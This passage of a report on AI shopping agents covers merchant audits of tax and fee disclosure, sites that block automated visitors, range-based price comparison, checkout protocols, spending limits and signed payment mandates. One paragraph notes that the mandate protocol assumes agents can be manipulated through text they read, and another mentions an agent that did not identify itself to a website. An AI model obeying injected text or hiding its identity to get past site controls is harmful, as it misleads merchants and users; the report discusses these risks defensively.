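These results come from one visit to each merchant. An AI assistant helped write the rating rules and then rated the terms under an author's direction, and nobody has rated them independently. The researchers accept that another rater could read the airline's refund terms differently. The findings about the missing tax and the fee notice that disappeared don't depend much on judgment.

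The researchers also looked for evidence that would hold up in a dispute. They saw no offer that a merchant had signed before checkout, so the agent's own record was the only evidence of what the pages showed. An agent can save the price and refund pages with almost no effort, but a merchant could question a record that only the buyer's side kept.

### Tax and shipping at 330 online shops

A larger assessment in October 2026 covered 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers. The request was for one item delivered to ZIP code 10001 in New York, at no more than 25% above the displayed price. A program with fixed rules read one product page per shop, along with the home page and any policy pages it found. The table shows the results for a simple web client, which downloads pages without opening a browser.

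| Could the program determine the full cost? | Shops |
|---|---|
| Yes | 18 |
| No, because of tax | 137 |
| No, because of shipping | 41 |
| No verdict | 134 |

The last row covers shops where the program could not find or read the right page, or where its rules did not produce a verdict. Of the 196 shops with a verdict, the full cost could be determined at 18, or about 9%. The count was also 18 when an automated browser replaced the simple client.

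The 18 shops published everything the rules required, but an agent could probably evaluate offers at many more. A total failed if the page mentioned tax without giving a rate or an amount, because the rules did not use published tax rates. But sales tax in New York City is just under 9%, so on a $100 item the 25% margin leaves about $15 for shipping after tax. An agent that knew the rate could therefore have confirmed that the total was within budget at any of the 137 shops that displayed a modest shipping charge and had no other mandatory fees.

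The rules also made many mistakes. An AI model checked 192 of their verdicts on costs, delivery and refunds, and agreed with 62%. It agreed with 85% of the passes but only 57% of the failures, mostly because the rules had missed terms that were on the page. More than 18 shops may therefore have a determinate total. The audit can't show how many more, because it also covered other terms and its sample wasn't representative. No person reviewed the disagreements.

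Running the program again the next day changed the results of only 1.5% of its checks on the shops' offers and terms, which shows that the program was consistent but not that it was accurate. The program ran from Canada, and 30 shops gave the simple client prices in Canadian dollars or pounds, although the request was for delivery to New York. The sample was not random. A commercial partner of the researchers' company, which has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, supplied 240 of the 330 names.

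### Websites that turn agents away

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also tried to open the home pages of 555 merchant websites with two automated programs that identified themselves, a simple web client and a browser running without a visible window. Neither could read 105 of the pages (18.9%). The share of pages neither could read was 8% for lodging and hospitality, 29% for retail and 43% for travel, although the travel figure covers only 35 sites.

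If each retail site independently has a 29% chance of being unreadable, an agent comparing four sellers has only about a one in four chance of being able to read all their sites.

An agent in the user's own browser may see prices that an agent on a remote computer cannot. Three of the four merchants in the detailed assessment blocked the automated visitors at their offer pages, but all three sites opened in an ordinary browser on a person's own device, where an AI assistant browsed and the person approved each step.

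The study does not show that websites reject agents for identifying themselves, because the researchers deliberately sent no disguised visitor for comparison. Some sites may block all automated traffic or all visitors from Canada. Websites may also admit agents that carry a verified digital signature, which the agents in the study lacked.

The law on agents that don't identify themselves to websites is unsettled. In August 2026, a US appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent worked inside its users' Amazon accounts. According to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to identify the agent to Amazon's website. If a site blocks an agent, the agent can avoid this legal uncertainty by asking the user to open the page or by naming the seller it could not check.

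### How an agent can get the missing figure

The simplest remedy is for the agent to enter the dates for a hotel or the delivery address for a shop, since sellers often need them to calculate a price. A ZIP code may be enough for an estimate, so the agent doesn't always have to reveal the user's full address. Entering these details won't reveal charges that the seller leaves until later, and it can even remove information, as it did at the hotel whose fee notice disappeared once dates were entered.

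Visiting more pages also takes time and money. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) measured the time and cost of shopping tasks across WebMall's four simulated shops, using models from 2025. Agents that browsed ordinary pages took almost five minutes per task and cost $0.52 on average. Agents that called functions provided by the shops took about a minute and cost between $0.10 and $0.27. An extra fifty cents matters little when booking a hotel stay, but it may be more than the buyer would save on a carton of eggs.

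Using the shops' functions cost less than browsing but was not much better at finding the cheapest product. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrong products, browsing scored 0.61 and the shops' functions scored 0.60 or 0.63. Even with better access to shops, the agent has to recognize which products match the request.

The last page before payment gives the most reliable figure, but reaching it takes more steps and may require a login, a name and an email address. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues stopped before checkout partly because seemingly harmless steps can reserve scarce stock, create customer records or trigger messages. An agent that checks ten hotels this way could briefly hold ten rooms. Even the last page can leave out charges the guest pays on arrival, such as parking.

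An agent can instead estimate the tax from a published rate, which usually takes one search and gives the seller no information. If it does not know the exact rate, it can use the lowest and highest rates that could apply. The estimate will be wrong if the agent applies the rate to the wrong amount, overlooks a fixed tax per night, or misses an exemption. It will also leave out any mandatory fee that the seller has not mentioned.

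When none of this produces an exact total, the agent can report a range and name the missing charge. "$515 to $549, depending on the tax rate" is more useful to a traveler than "$477 plus tax". A range is less helpful to someone who wants the agent to finish the purchase without checking back, because the user still has to decide whether to accept the uncertainty. If a mandatory fee of unknown size may be missing, the agent can give only a minimum.

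### When a range is enough

Let L be the least an offer could cost and U the most. Offer B is certainly cheaper than offer A when

U(B) < L(A).

An agent can be sure that hotel B is cheaper than hotel A without knowing the exact taxes if B's highest possible total is below A's lowest. Before tax, the three-night stays came to $522 at A, including its resort fee, and $477 at B. If the agent knows only that each hotel's tax rate is between 8% and 15%, it can work out that B costs at most $548.55 and A at least $563.76, so B is cheaper.

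| Three nights | With 8% tax | With 15% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | $563.76 | $600.30 |
| Hotel B | $515.16 | $548.55 |

Hotel B is cheaper even if it charges the highest rate and hotel A charges the lowest. The agent can choose it without finding either hotel's total, as long as the pages include every other mandatory charge.

The agent can sometimes use the same range to check whether a hotel fits a budget. With $560 to spend, hotel B fits whatever the tax is. With $540, it might not, so the agent has to find the rate. With $500, the agent can reject both hotels because even their lowest possible totals are too high.

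If the ranges overlap, the agent may still be able to rank the offers. Suppose hotel A cost $500 before tax. Its lowest total would be $540, which is less than hotel B's highest total of $548.55, so the ranges would overlap. But if the agent knows that the same percentage tax applies to the whole bill at both hotels, it can tell that B is cheaper without knowing the rate, because adding the same percentage to both prices cannot change their order.

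This method saves the most effort when there are many offers. The agent can calculate a price range for each one, drop those that cannot be the cheapest, and take only the rest to checkout. It must not drop an offer just because its maximum is high. Hotel B would have no maximum if it might charge an undisclosed fee, but it could still be the cheapest.

### What checkout protocols reveal

Some shops let agents request prices through a protocol, a shared format for exchanging data. Two of these protocols give the agent labeled amounts, so it doesn't have to find them on a web page. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created one, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Shopify and Google support the other, the Universal Commerce Protocol.

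| | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Universal Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Separate line | One or more separate lines |
| Delivery | Separate line, with a price for each option | Separate line, with a price for each option |
| Fees | Seller must return them; OpenAI's sample checkouts have no separate fee line | Separate line, with an optional breakdown |
| Final total | At checkout, after the agent supplies an address | At checkout |
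| Offers not chosen | Product price or estimated cart total | Product price or estimated cart total |

OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* shows why a field called "total" may not contain the full cost. In one example, a $3 item has a total of $3.30 with tax, but the buyer has not given an address and the checkout lists no delivery options. In a similar example with an address, standard delivery brings the total to $4.30, and express delivery would bring it to $8.30. An agent that compared the $3.30 with another shop's delivered price would be counting delivery for only one of the shops.

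The Universal Commerce Protocol itemizes fees more explicitly. In its example, a $49.99 purchase has $5.49 in fees, made up of a $3.99 service fee and a $1.50 recycling fee. Tax brings the total to $59.92. The seller may leave out the breakdown and return only the $5.49. The price lines don't show whether the buyer could have declined a fee, so the agent still has to check for added extras.

The separate amounts make arithmetic errors easier to catch. In Shi and colleagues' tests, language models usually missed a total that was 20% too high, but ordinary software can check whether the lines add up to the total. If they don't, the protocol forbids an agent's platform from completing the purchase by itself. But the protocol permits this check without requiring it, and a seller would pass by listing the extra 20% as a fee.

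#### Prices for the offers not chosen

Under both protocols, the agent gets the final total before payment, but only for a product it has taken to checkout. In Stripe's *Search products and complete payments with Universal Commerce Protocol*, the agent picks a product and supplies the delivery details, and the seller returns the total. The agent then asks the buyer to approve the payment.

For the other offers, the agent starts with catalog prices, which are for the product itself. These prices are not binding, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Capability*. The agent can get closer to the full cost by building a cart at each shop, which requires no payment details. Under the same protocol's *Cart Capability*, cart totals are estimates that may leave out tax or delivery. Carts in the Agentic Commerce Protocol have the same limitation, according to software documentation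 on pkg.go.dev.

A cart estimate might therefore leave out the $10 courier charge that made seller C's ticket the most expensive. The agent can improve the estimate by sending the buyer's postal code. If it sends no location, the shop may infer one from the internet connection, so an agent running on a computer in another state could get the wrong tax.

The agent could instead open a checkout at every shop, but a checkout in the Universal Commerce Protocol is meant for buyers who are ready to buy. Shopify limits checkout calls more strictly than cart calls and recommends using carts for estimates. An agent comparing twenty shops could estimate the cost at each with a cart, then open checkouts only at the few whose estimated cost ranges overlap.

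Sellers can attach refund policies to products in the catalog, so an agent may be able to rule out products with unsuitable terms before it builds a cart. The policy field is optional, and an agent that finds it empty should not assume the buyer can return the product.

Few merchants outside retail offer any of this yet. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found a Universal Commerce Protocol profile on 28 of the 429 websites they could check, and 24 of those 28 belonged to retailers. Hotel fees and airline bag charges can change a ranking much more than most shipping charges do, but an agent usually still has to find them on ordinary web pages.

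## How should the instruction, the spending limit and the point of asking be set?

The user should specify what they need, ask for the lowest full cost, and set refund terms and a spending limit. The spending limit caps the loss from a bad choice but doesn't help the agent choose well. The agent should ask a question when the answer is likely to save enough to justify the interruption, and it should usually ask before it starts searching.

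### Rewriting a vague request

Suppose a traveler types, "Find me the cheapest flight from Boston to Chicago on March 9, back on the 12th." They will bring a cabin bag, and there is a one in five chance that they will have to cancel the trip. The agent finds the three invented flights from the earlier comparison. X costs $118 plus $90 for the bag, Y costs $176 with the bag, and Z costs $204 with the bag and a full refund. An agent that takes "cheapest" literally books X, and the traveler pays $208.

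The traveler could have written this instead:

> Book a return flight from Boston to Chicago for one adult, leaving on March 9 and returning on March 12. I will take a cabin bag of 22 × 14 × 9 inches both ways. Choose the lowest full cost, including taxes, mandatory fees and the bag, even if I would pay for the bag later. I must be able to cancel until the day before departure and get all my money back, not a credit. The full cost must not exceed $230. Do not add seats, insurance or other extras. If you cannot work out the most a flight could cost me, do not book it, and tell me which charge is missing. Before you pay, show me the itemized total and the runner-up.

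The table shows how the choice changes as the request becomes more specific, assuming X's airline keeps the bag fee if the traveler cancels.

| Request | Flight chosen | Full cost | Loss if the trip falls through |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheapest flight", taken literally | X | $208 | $208 |
| Lowest full cost with a cabin bag | Y | $176 | $176 |
| Lowest full cost with a cabin bag and a refund | Z | $204 | $0 |

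The bag's dimensions let the agent check each airline's allowance. The words "even if I would pay for the bag later" keep the agent from omitting a charge the traveler would pay at the airport.

A strict refund condition can be expensive. If Z cost $400, most travelers would rather book Y and risk losing $176. A traveler who cares only about the average cost can instead limit how much extra to pay for a refundable ticket. With a one in five chance of canceling, a refundable ticket is worth up to $176/0.8, or $220, which is $44 more than Y. The traveler could then tell the agent, "Choose a refundable ticket if it costs no more than $44 extra." The agent would still book Z at $204 but would switch to Y if Z rose above $220. A traveler who can't afford to lose the fare should keep the strict condition.

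Most of the request is the same for every trip, so the user can save it and change only the route, dates, bag, refund terms and limit. Writing it from scratch each time might take more time than it saves.

### Why a spending limit isn't enough

All three flights cost less than $230 with the bag. An agent whose only other instruction is to stay under that limit can book X for $208, even though Y costs $32 less. If the limit is B and the cheapest suitable offer costs *m*, the agent can waste up to B − *m* without breaking the limit, which is $54 here.

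A tighter limit doesn't solve this. A limit of $180 would leave only Y, but the traveler would have to know the fares before the search to choose that number. If Y then rose by $10, the agent would find nothing it could book.

A limit on the payment works even less well here. The payment for X before the bag fee is $118, so any payment limit low enough to block X also blocks Y and Z. The agent therefore has to apply the $230 limit to its own estimate of the full cost, or buy the bag in the same payment as the ticket.

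A spending limit still helps prevent expensive mistakes. The user should set it at the price above which they would rather not travel or would want to think again, and let the agent compare offers below that to find the best one.

### A procedure for the agent

1. List the user's conditions, and ask about any missing need that is likely to change the choice.
2. Collect offers from several sellers. Reject those that clearly fail a condition, but don't shorten the list by keeping only the lowest base prices.
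3. Calculate the full cost of each remaining offer, or the least and the most it could be.
4. Compare the offers on the same basis, with the same dates, people, bags, taxes and currency.
5. Take the cheapest suitable offer to checkout, and remove anything the user didn't request.
6. Add any charges the user will pay later to the amount due. If the offer now costs more than the runner-up, return to the list.
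7. Show the user the itemized total, the runner-up and any sellers that the agent couldn't check.
8. Pay only if the full cost is within the limit and the user has approved the purchase, either now or in advance.

The agent should go back to the runner-up when the price of its first choice rises above the runner-up's. Suppose a traveler with a bag doesn't need a refund, so Y is the cheapest at $176 and Z is next at $204. If Y rises to $190 at checkout, it is still the best choice. If it rises to $210, the agent should check that Z still costs $204 before switching to it.

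Some checkouts make repeated checks easy. In OpenAI's checkout specification, the shop returns the complete cart whenever the items, delivery or discounts change, and the final cart when the purchase goes through. The agent can run the same comparison after each change, but it should leave adding up the charges to ordinary software.

For the rewritten request, the agent's report could look like this:

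| | Z (recommended) | Y (runner-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Fare, including taxes | $204 | $176 |
| Cabin bag, both ways | Included | Included |
| Extras | None | None |
| **Full cost** | **$204** | **$176** |
| Refund | Full, until the day before departure | None |

Y does not meet the refund condition, but it is worth reporting because a traveler who sees that the condition adds $28 to the price may decide to take the risk. When several offers meet every condition, the agent should also report the next cheapest of those.

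The procedure has not been tested as a whole, though researchers have tried some of the steps separately, and detailed checks sometimes made agents complete fewer purchases. The procedure takes time, so it suits a flight or a hotel better than a carton of eggs, for which comparing two or three delivered prices is probably enough.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the traveler needs a cabin bag, and refunds don't matter. Let *b* be the probability that they need one both ways. X then costs $118 + $90*b* on average, and Y always costs $176. If *b* is 0.5, X costs an average of $163, so it is the better guess.

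If the agent asks, it can book Y for a traveler with a bag and X for one without. The average cost is then half of $176 plus half of $118, or $147, so asking saves $16 on average.

For any value of *b*, the value of asking is

min(118 + 90*b*, 176) − (118 + 58*b*).

The first part is the average cost of the better guess, and the second is the average cost when the agent knows the answer. A traveler with a bag overpays $32 on X, and a traveler without one overpays $58 on Y. X is therefore the better guess until *b* reaches 58/90, or about 64%, and asking is worth 32*b*. Above that, Y is the better guess and asking is worth 58(1 − *b*).

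| Chance of needing a bag | Better guess | Average cost without asking | Average cost after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | X | $122.50 | $120.90 | $1.60 |
| 25% | X | $140.50 | $132.50 | $8.00 |
| 50% | X | $163.00 | $147.00 | $16.00 |
| 80% | Y | $176.00 | $164.40 | $11.60 |
| 95% | Y | $176.00 | $173.10 | $2.90 |

Asking is worth the most, about $20.60, when *b* is 64% and the two guesses are equally good. It is worth nothing if every answer leads to the same flight. For example, if Y cost $100, it would be cheaper than X with or without a bag.

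#### The cost of interrupting

Answering a question about a bag takes perhaps half a minute. The FTC valued consumers' time at roughly $21 an hour, so that half minute is worth about 18 cents, far less than the answer is worth at any probability in the table.

If the user has left the computer, the fare may rise while the agent waits for an answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that waiting adds $40 to whichever fare the agent books. This adds $4 to the cost of asking, so asking is worthwhile only if *b* is between about 13% and 93%.

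An agent that asks at the start avoids most of the disruption because the user is still there. It doesn't have the fares yet, so it can't calculate what the answer is worth, but needing a bag or a refundable ticket changes which flight is cheapest often enough to justify asking about both. Smaller questions, such as seat choice, can wait until the agent has checked whether they affect the choice of flight.

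The agent should also limit how many questions it asks. Tang and colleagues found that supervising an agent added to people's mental workload. A user who gets many questions may start answering carelessly.

#### Stored preferences and defaults

An agent can avoid some questions by remembering what the user did before. Suppose its record of whether this traveler usually takes a cabin bag is right 90% of the time, both for trips that need a bag and for trips that don't. If half of all trips need one, following the record costs $151.50 on average. That saves $11.50 of the $16 that an answer from the user would save. Asking would save the other $4.50 on average, so it still makes sense when the user is available.

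Records can be wrong for a particular trip, as when a traveler who takes only a backpack to meetings needs a suitcase for a wedding. The agent can guard against this by stating its assumption where the user will see it, such as "priced with one cabin bag, as on your last three trips".

Without a record, the agent needs a default. For these two flights, it should assume a bag only if the chance of needing one is above 64%. The threshold is higher than 50% because an unused bag allowance wastes $58, while wrongly leaving out the bag costs $32. For optional extras such as insurance, the agent should decline by default.

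#### Showing two options

Sometimes the user's answer depends on the prices. A traveler who usually brings a cabin bag would say yes if asked whether they need one, but might pack lighter to save $58. The agent can offer "X for $118 with a backpack, or Y for $176 with a cabin bag" and let the traveler choose.

It also works better for the agent to offer two options than to ask for a number that people don't know. Few travelers can say whether their chance of canceling is above 14%, the point at which Z becomes cheaper than Y on average. They can more easily decide whether a full refund is worth $28.

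Asking the user a question is better for facts that affect many offers, such as the number of travelers or the size of a bag, because the agent can use one answer to reprice the whole list. Showing the user two options is better near the end of the search, when the offers differ in a way that only the user can value. Both prices must include every fee the user would pay, or the user will be comparing incomplete prices.

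### What do Google's signed mandates prove?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets an agent show that a user authorized a purchase. The first version had an intent mandate, for instructions signed in advance, and a cart mandate, for a specific cart. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has open and closed mandates instead. An open mandate sets the conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate covers one particular purchase.

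Both kinds include a Checkout Mandate for the merchant, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate for the payment companies, which covers what the agent may spend.

If the user is present, the merchant signs the checkout and the user approves it on a screen controlled by ordinary software rather than a language model. If the user will be away, they approve the open mandates beforehand. When the agent later finds a purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant then checks the cart against the user's conditions, and the card or wallet provider checks the payment.

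Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol introduced purchases that an agent makes while the user is absent. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards, now oversees the protocol.

#### Which mistakes the conditions can stop

The standard conditions in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* are fairly narrow. For the cart, the user can specify the merchants and items. For the payment, the user can set an amount range, a total budget, the payees, the cards, the dates and how often the agent may pay.

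| Problem | Do the standard conditions stop it? |
|---|---|
| Insurance that the seller lists as an extra item | Yes |
| Mandatory fee | Only if it takes the payment over the limit |
| Bag fee the user pays later | No |
| Strict refund terms | No |
| A cheaper offer from another seller | No |

The protection against added items is strong because the cart must contain only the approved items in the approved quantities. An unrequested insurance policy makes the purchase fail, but a seller could avoid this check by listing the insurance as a fee.

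Suppose the traveler with a cabin bag signs a mandate that lists flights X, Y and Z as acceptable and limits the payment to $230. The agent buys X for $118. Every signature is valid and the purchase meets every condition, but the traveler ends up paying $208 and has no right to a refund.

Developers can add new conditions, such as one for refunds. A merchant whose software doesn't recognize a condition must treat it as failed, which may bring the user back to approve the purchase in person. The rule is safe, but a refund condition would work without interruption only at merchants that support it. "Cheapest" is harder to turn into a condition because a merchant sees only its own cart and can't check what other sellers charge.

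The documentation acknowledges this limit. It assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from manipulating an agent through the text it reads, and relies on the signed conditions to keep the harm from a poor choice "strictly bounded".

#### What a signature is evidence of

A valid mandate shows which conditions or cart somebody approved, which checkout the merchant offered, and that nobody altered either afterward. The signature may not be the user's own, because AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign after getting the user's consent. The evidence is then only as reliable as that company's approval process.

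The agent writes the mandate after it has decided what the user wants, and AP2 does not cover how it decides. If the agent leaves out the cabin bag, the traveler has to notice the omission on the approval screen. The protocol helps by requiring the agent to repeat back its understanding of what to buy before it buys anything in the user's absence.

If a user misses the mistake and signs, their signature may be used as evidence against them. The original AP2 specification gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red ones. If the user approved the cart, the signed cart containing the blue shoes is the main evidence in a dispute. If the agent bought the shoes on its own and broke the user's conditions, the signed conditions show the discrepancy. The specification offers this only as a guide, and each payment network sets its own liability rules. The traveler on flight X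 would have a weak case either way, because the purchase broke none of the signed conditions.

Merchants can also ask for clarification. In the original specification's example, a user authorizes an agent to spend up to $1,000 on two concert tickets close to the stage, and the merchant has three kinds of seats that qualify. It can ask the user to pick, or it can sell the agent the cheapest. The merchant decides which to do, and it has a reason not to ask if it fears losing the sale.

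Open mandates should also expire quickly, since fares and plans change. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last an hour.

The card industry is working on similar records. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof log of what users authorized, as a basis for common standards. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, banks and card networks to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do. Those groups don't routinely share that information today. Sharing it should make unauthorized purchases easier to dispute, but a bank that sees "cheapest flight, up to $230" still can't tell whether the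 traveler had a bag.

### When do current products ask for approval?

The main products document different rules for approving a purchase:

| Product or setting | What happens before payment |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | The user confirms each booking or payment |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user reviews the items, total and card, then passes a security check |
| Google's agentic checkout | The user confirms a total, and the purchase fails if the price has risen |
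| Shop app, default setting | The agent prepares the checkout and the user pays |
| Shop app, agent allowed to pay | The agent pays without further approval, within a budget |
| AP2, user absent | The user approves conditions in advance, and the agent signs the purchase |

ChatGPT's cloud browser also has a separate permission for opening websites, and by default it asks before visiting each new site, Notebookcheck reports. Users can instead let ChatGPT check addresses and stop only when something looks unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Under any of these settings, users still confirm each booking and payment.

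Under the default, an agent that compares ten unfamiliar airlines may interrupt the user ten times before it has a single price, without learning whether the traveler has a bag. With automatic checks, the user could give more attention to that question and to the final total, but would have less control over which sites the agent visits.

These rules can change quickly. When the cloud browser launched, it worked only on public pages and could not sign in to websites or complete payments, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page. Users can now sign in through a secure form. OpenAI says the cloud browser's predecessor, ChatGPT agent, required users to watch it work on certain sites.

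Every approval in the table concerns a purchase the agent has already chosen or conditions it has already written. None of these rules requires the agent to ask about bags or show the runner-up, so the user should ask for both in the request.

How much a user should delegate depends on how much a mistake would cost and whether they can undo it. A user can reasonably approve repeat orders of household goods in advance if the shop accepts returns and each order has a low spending limit. The user should check a non-refundable flight before the agent books it, because they may be unable to recover the fare if the agent has misunderstood the request.
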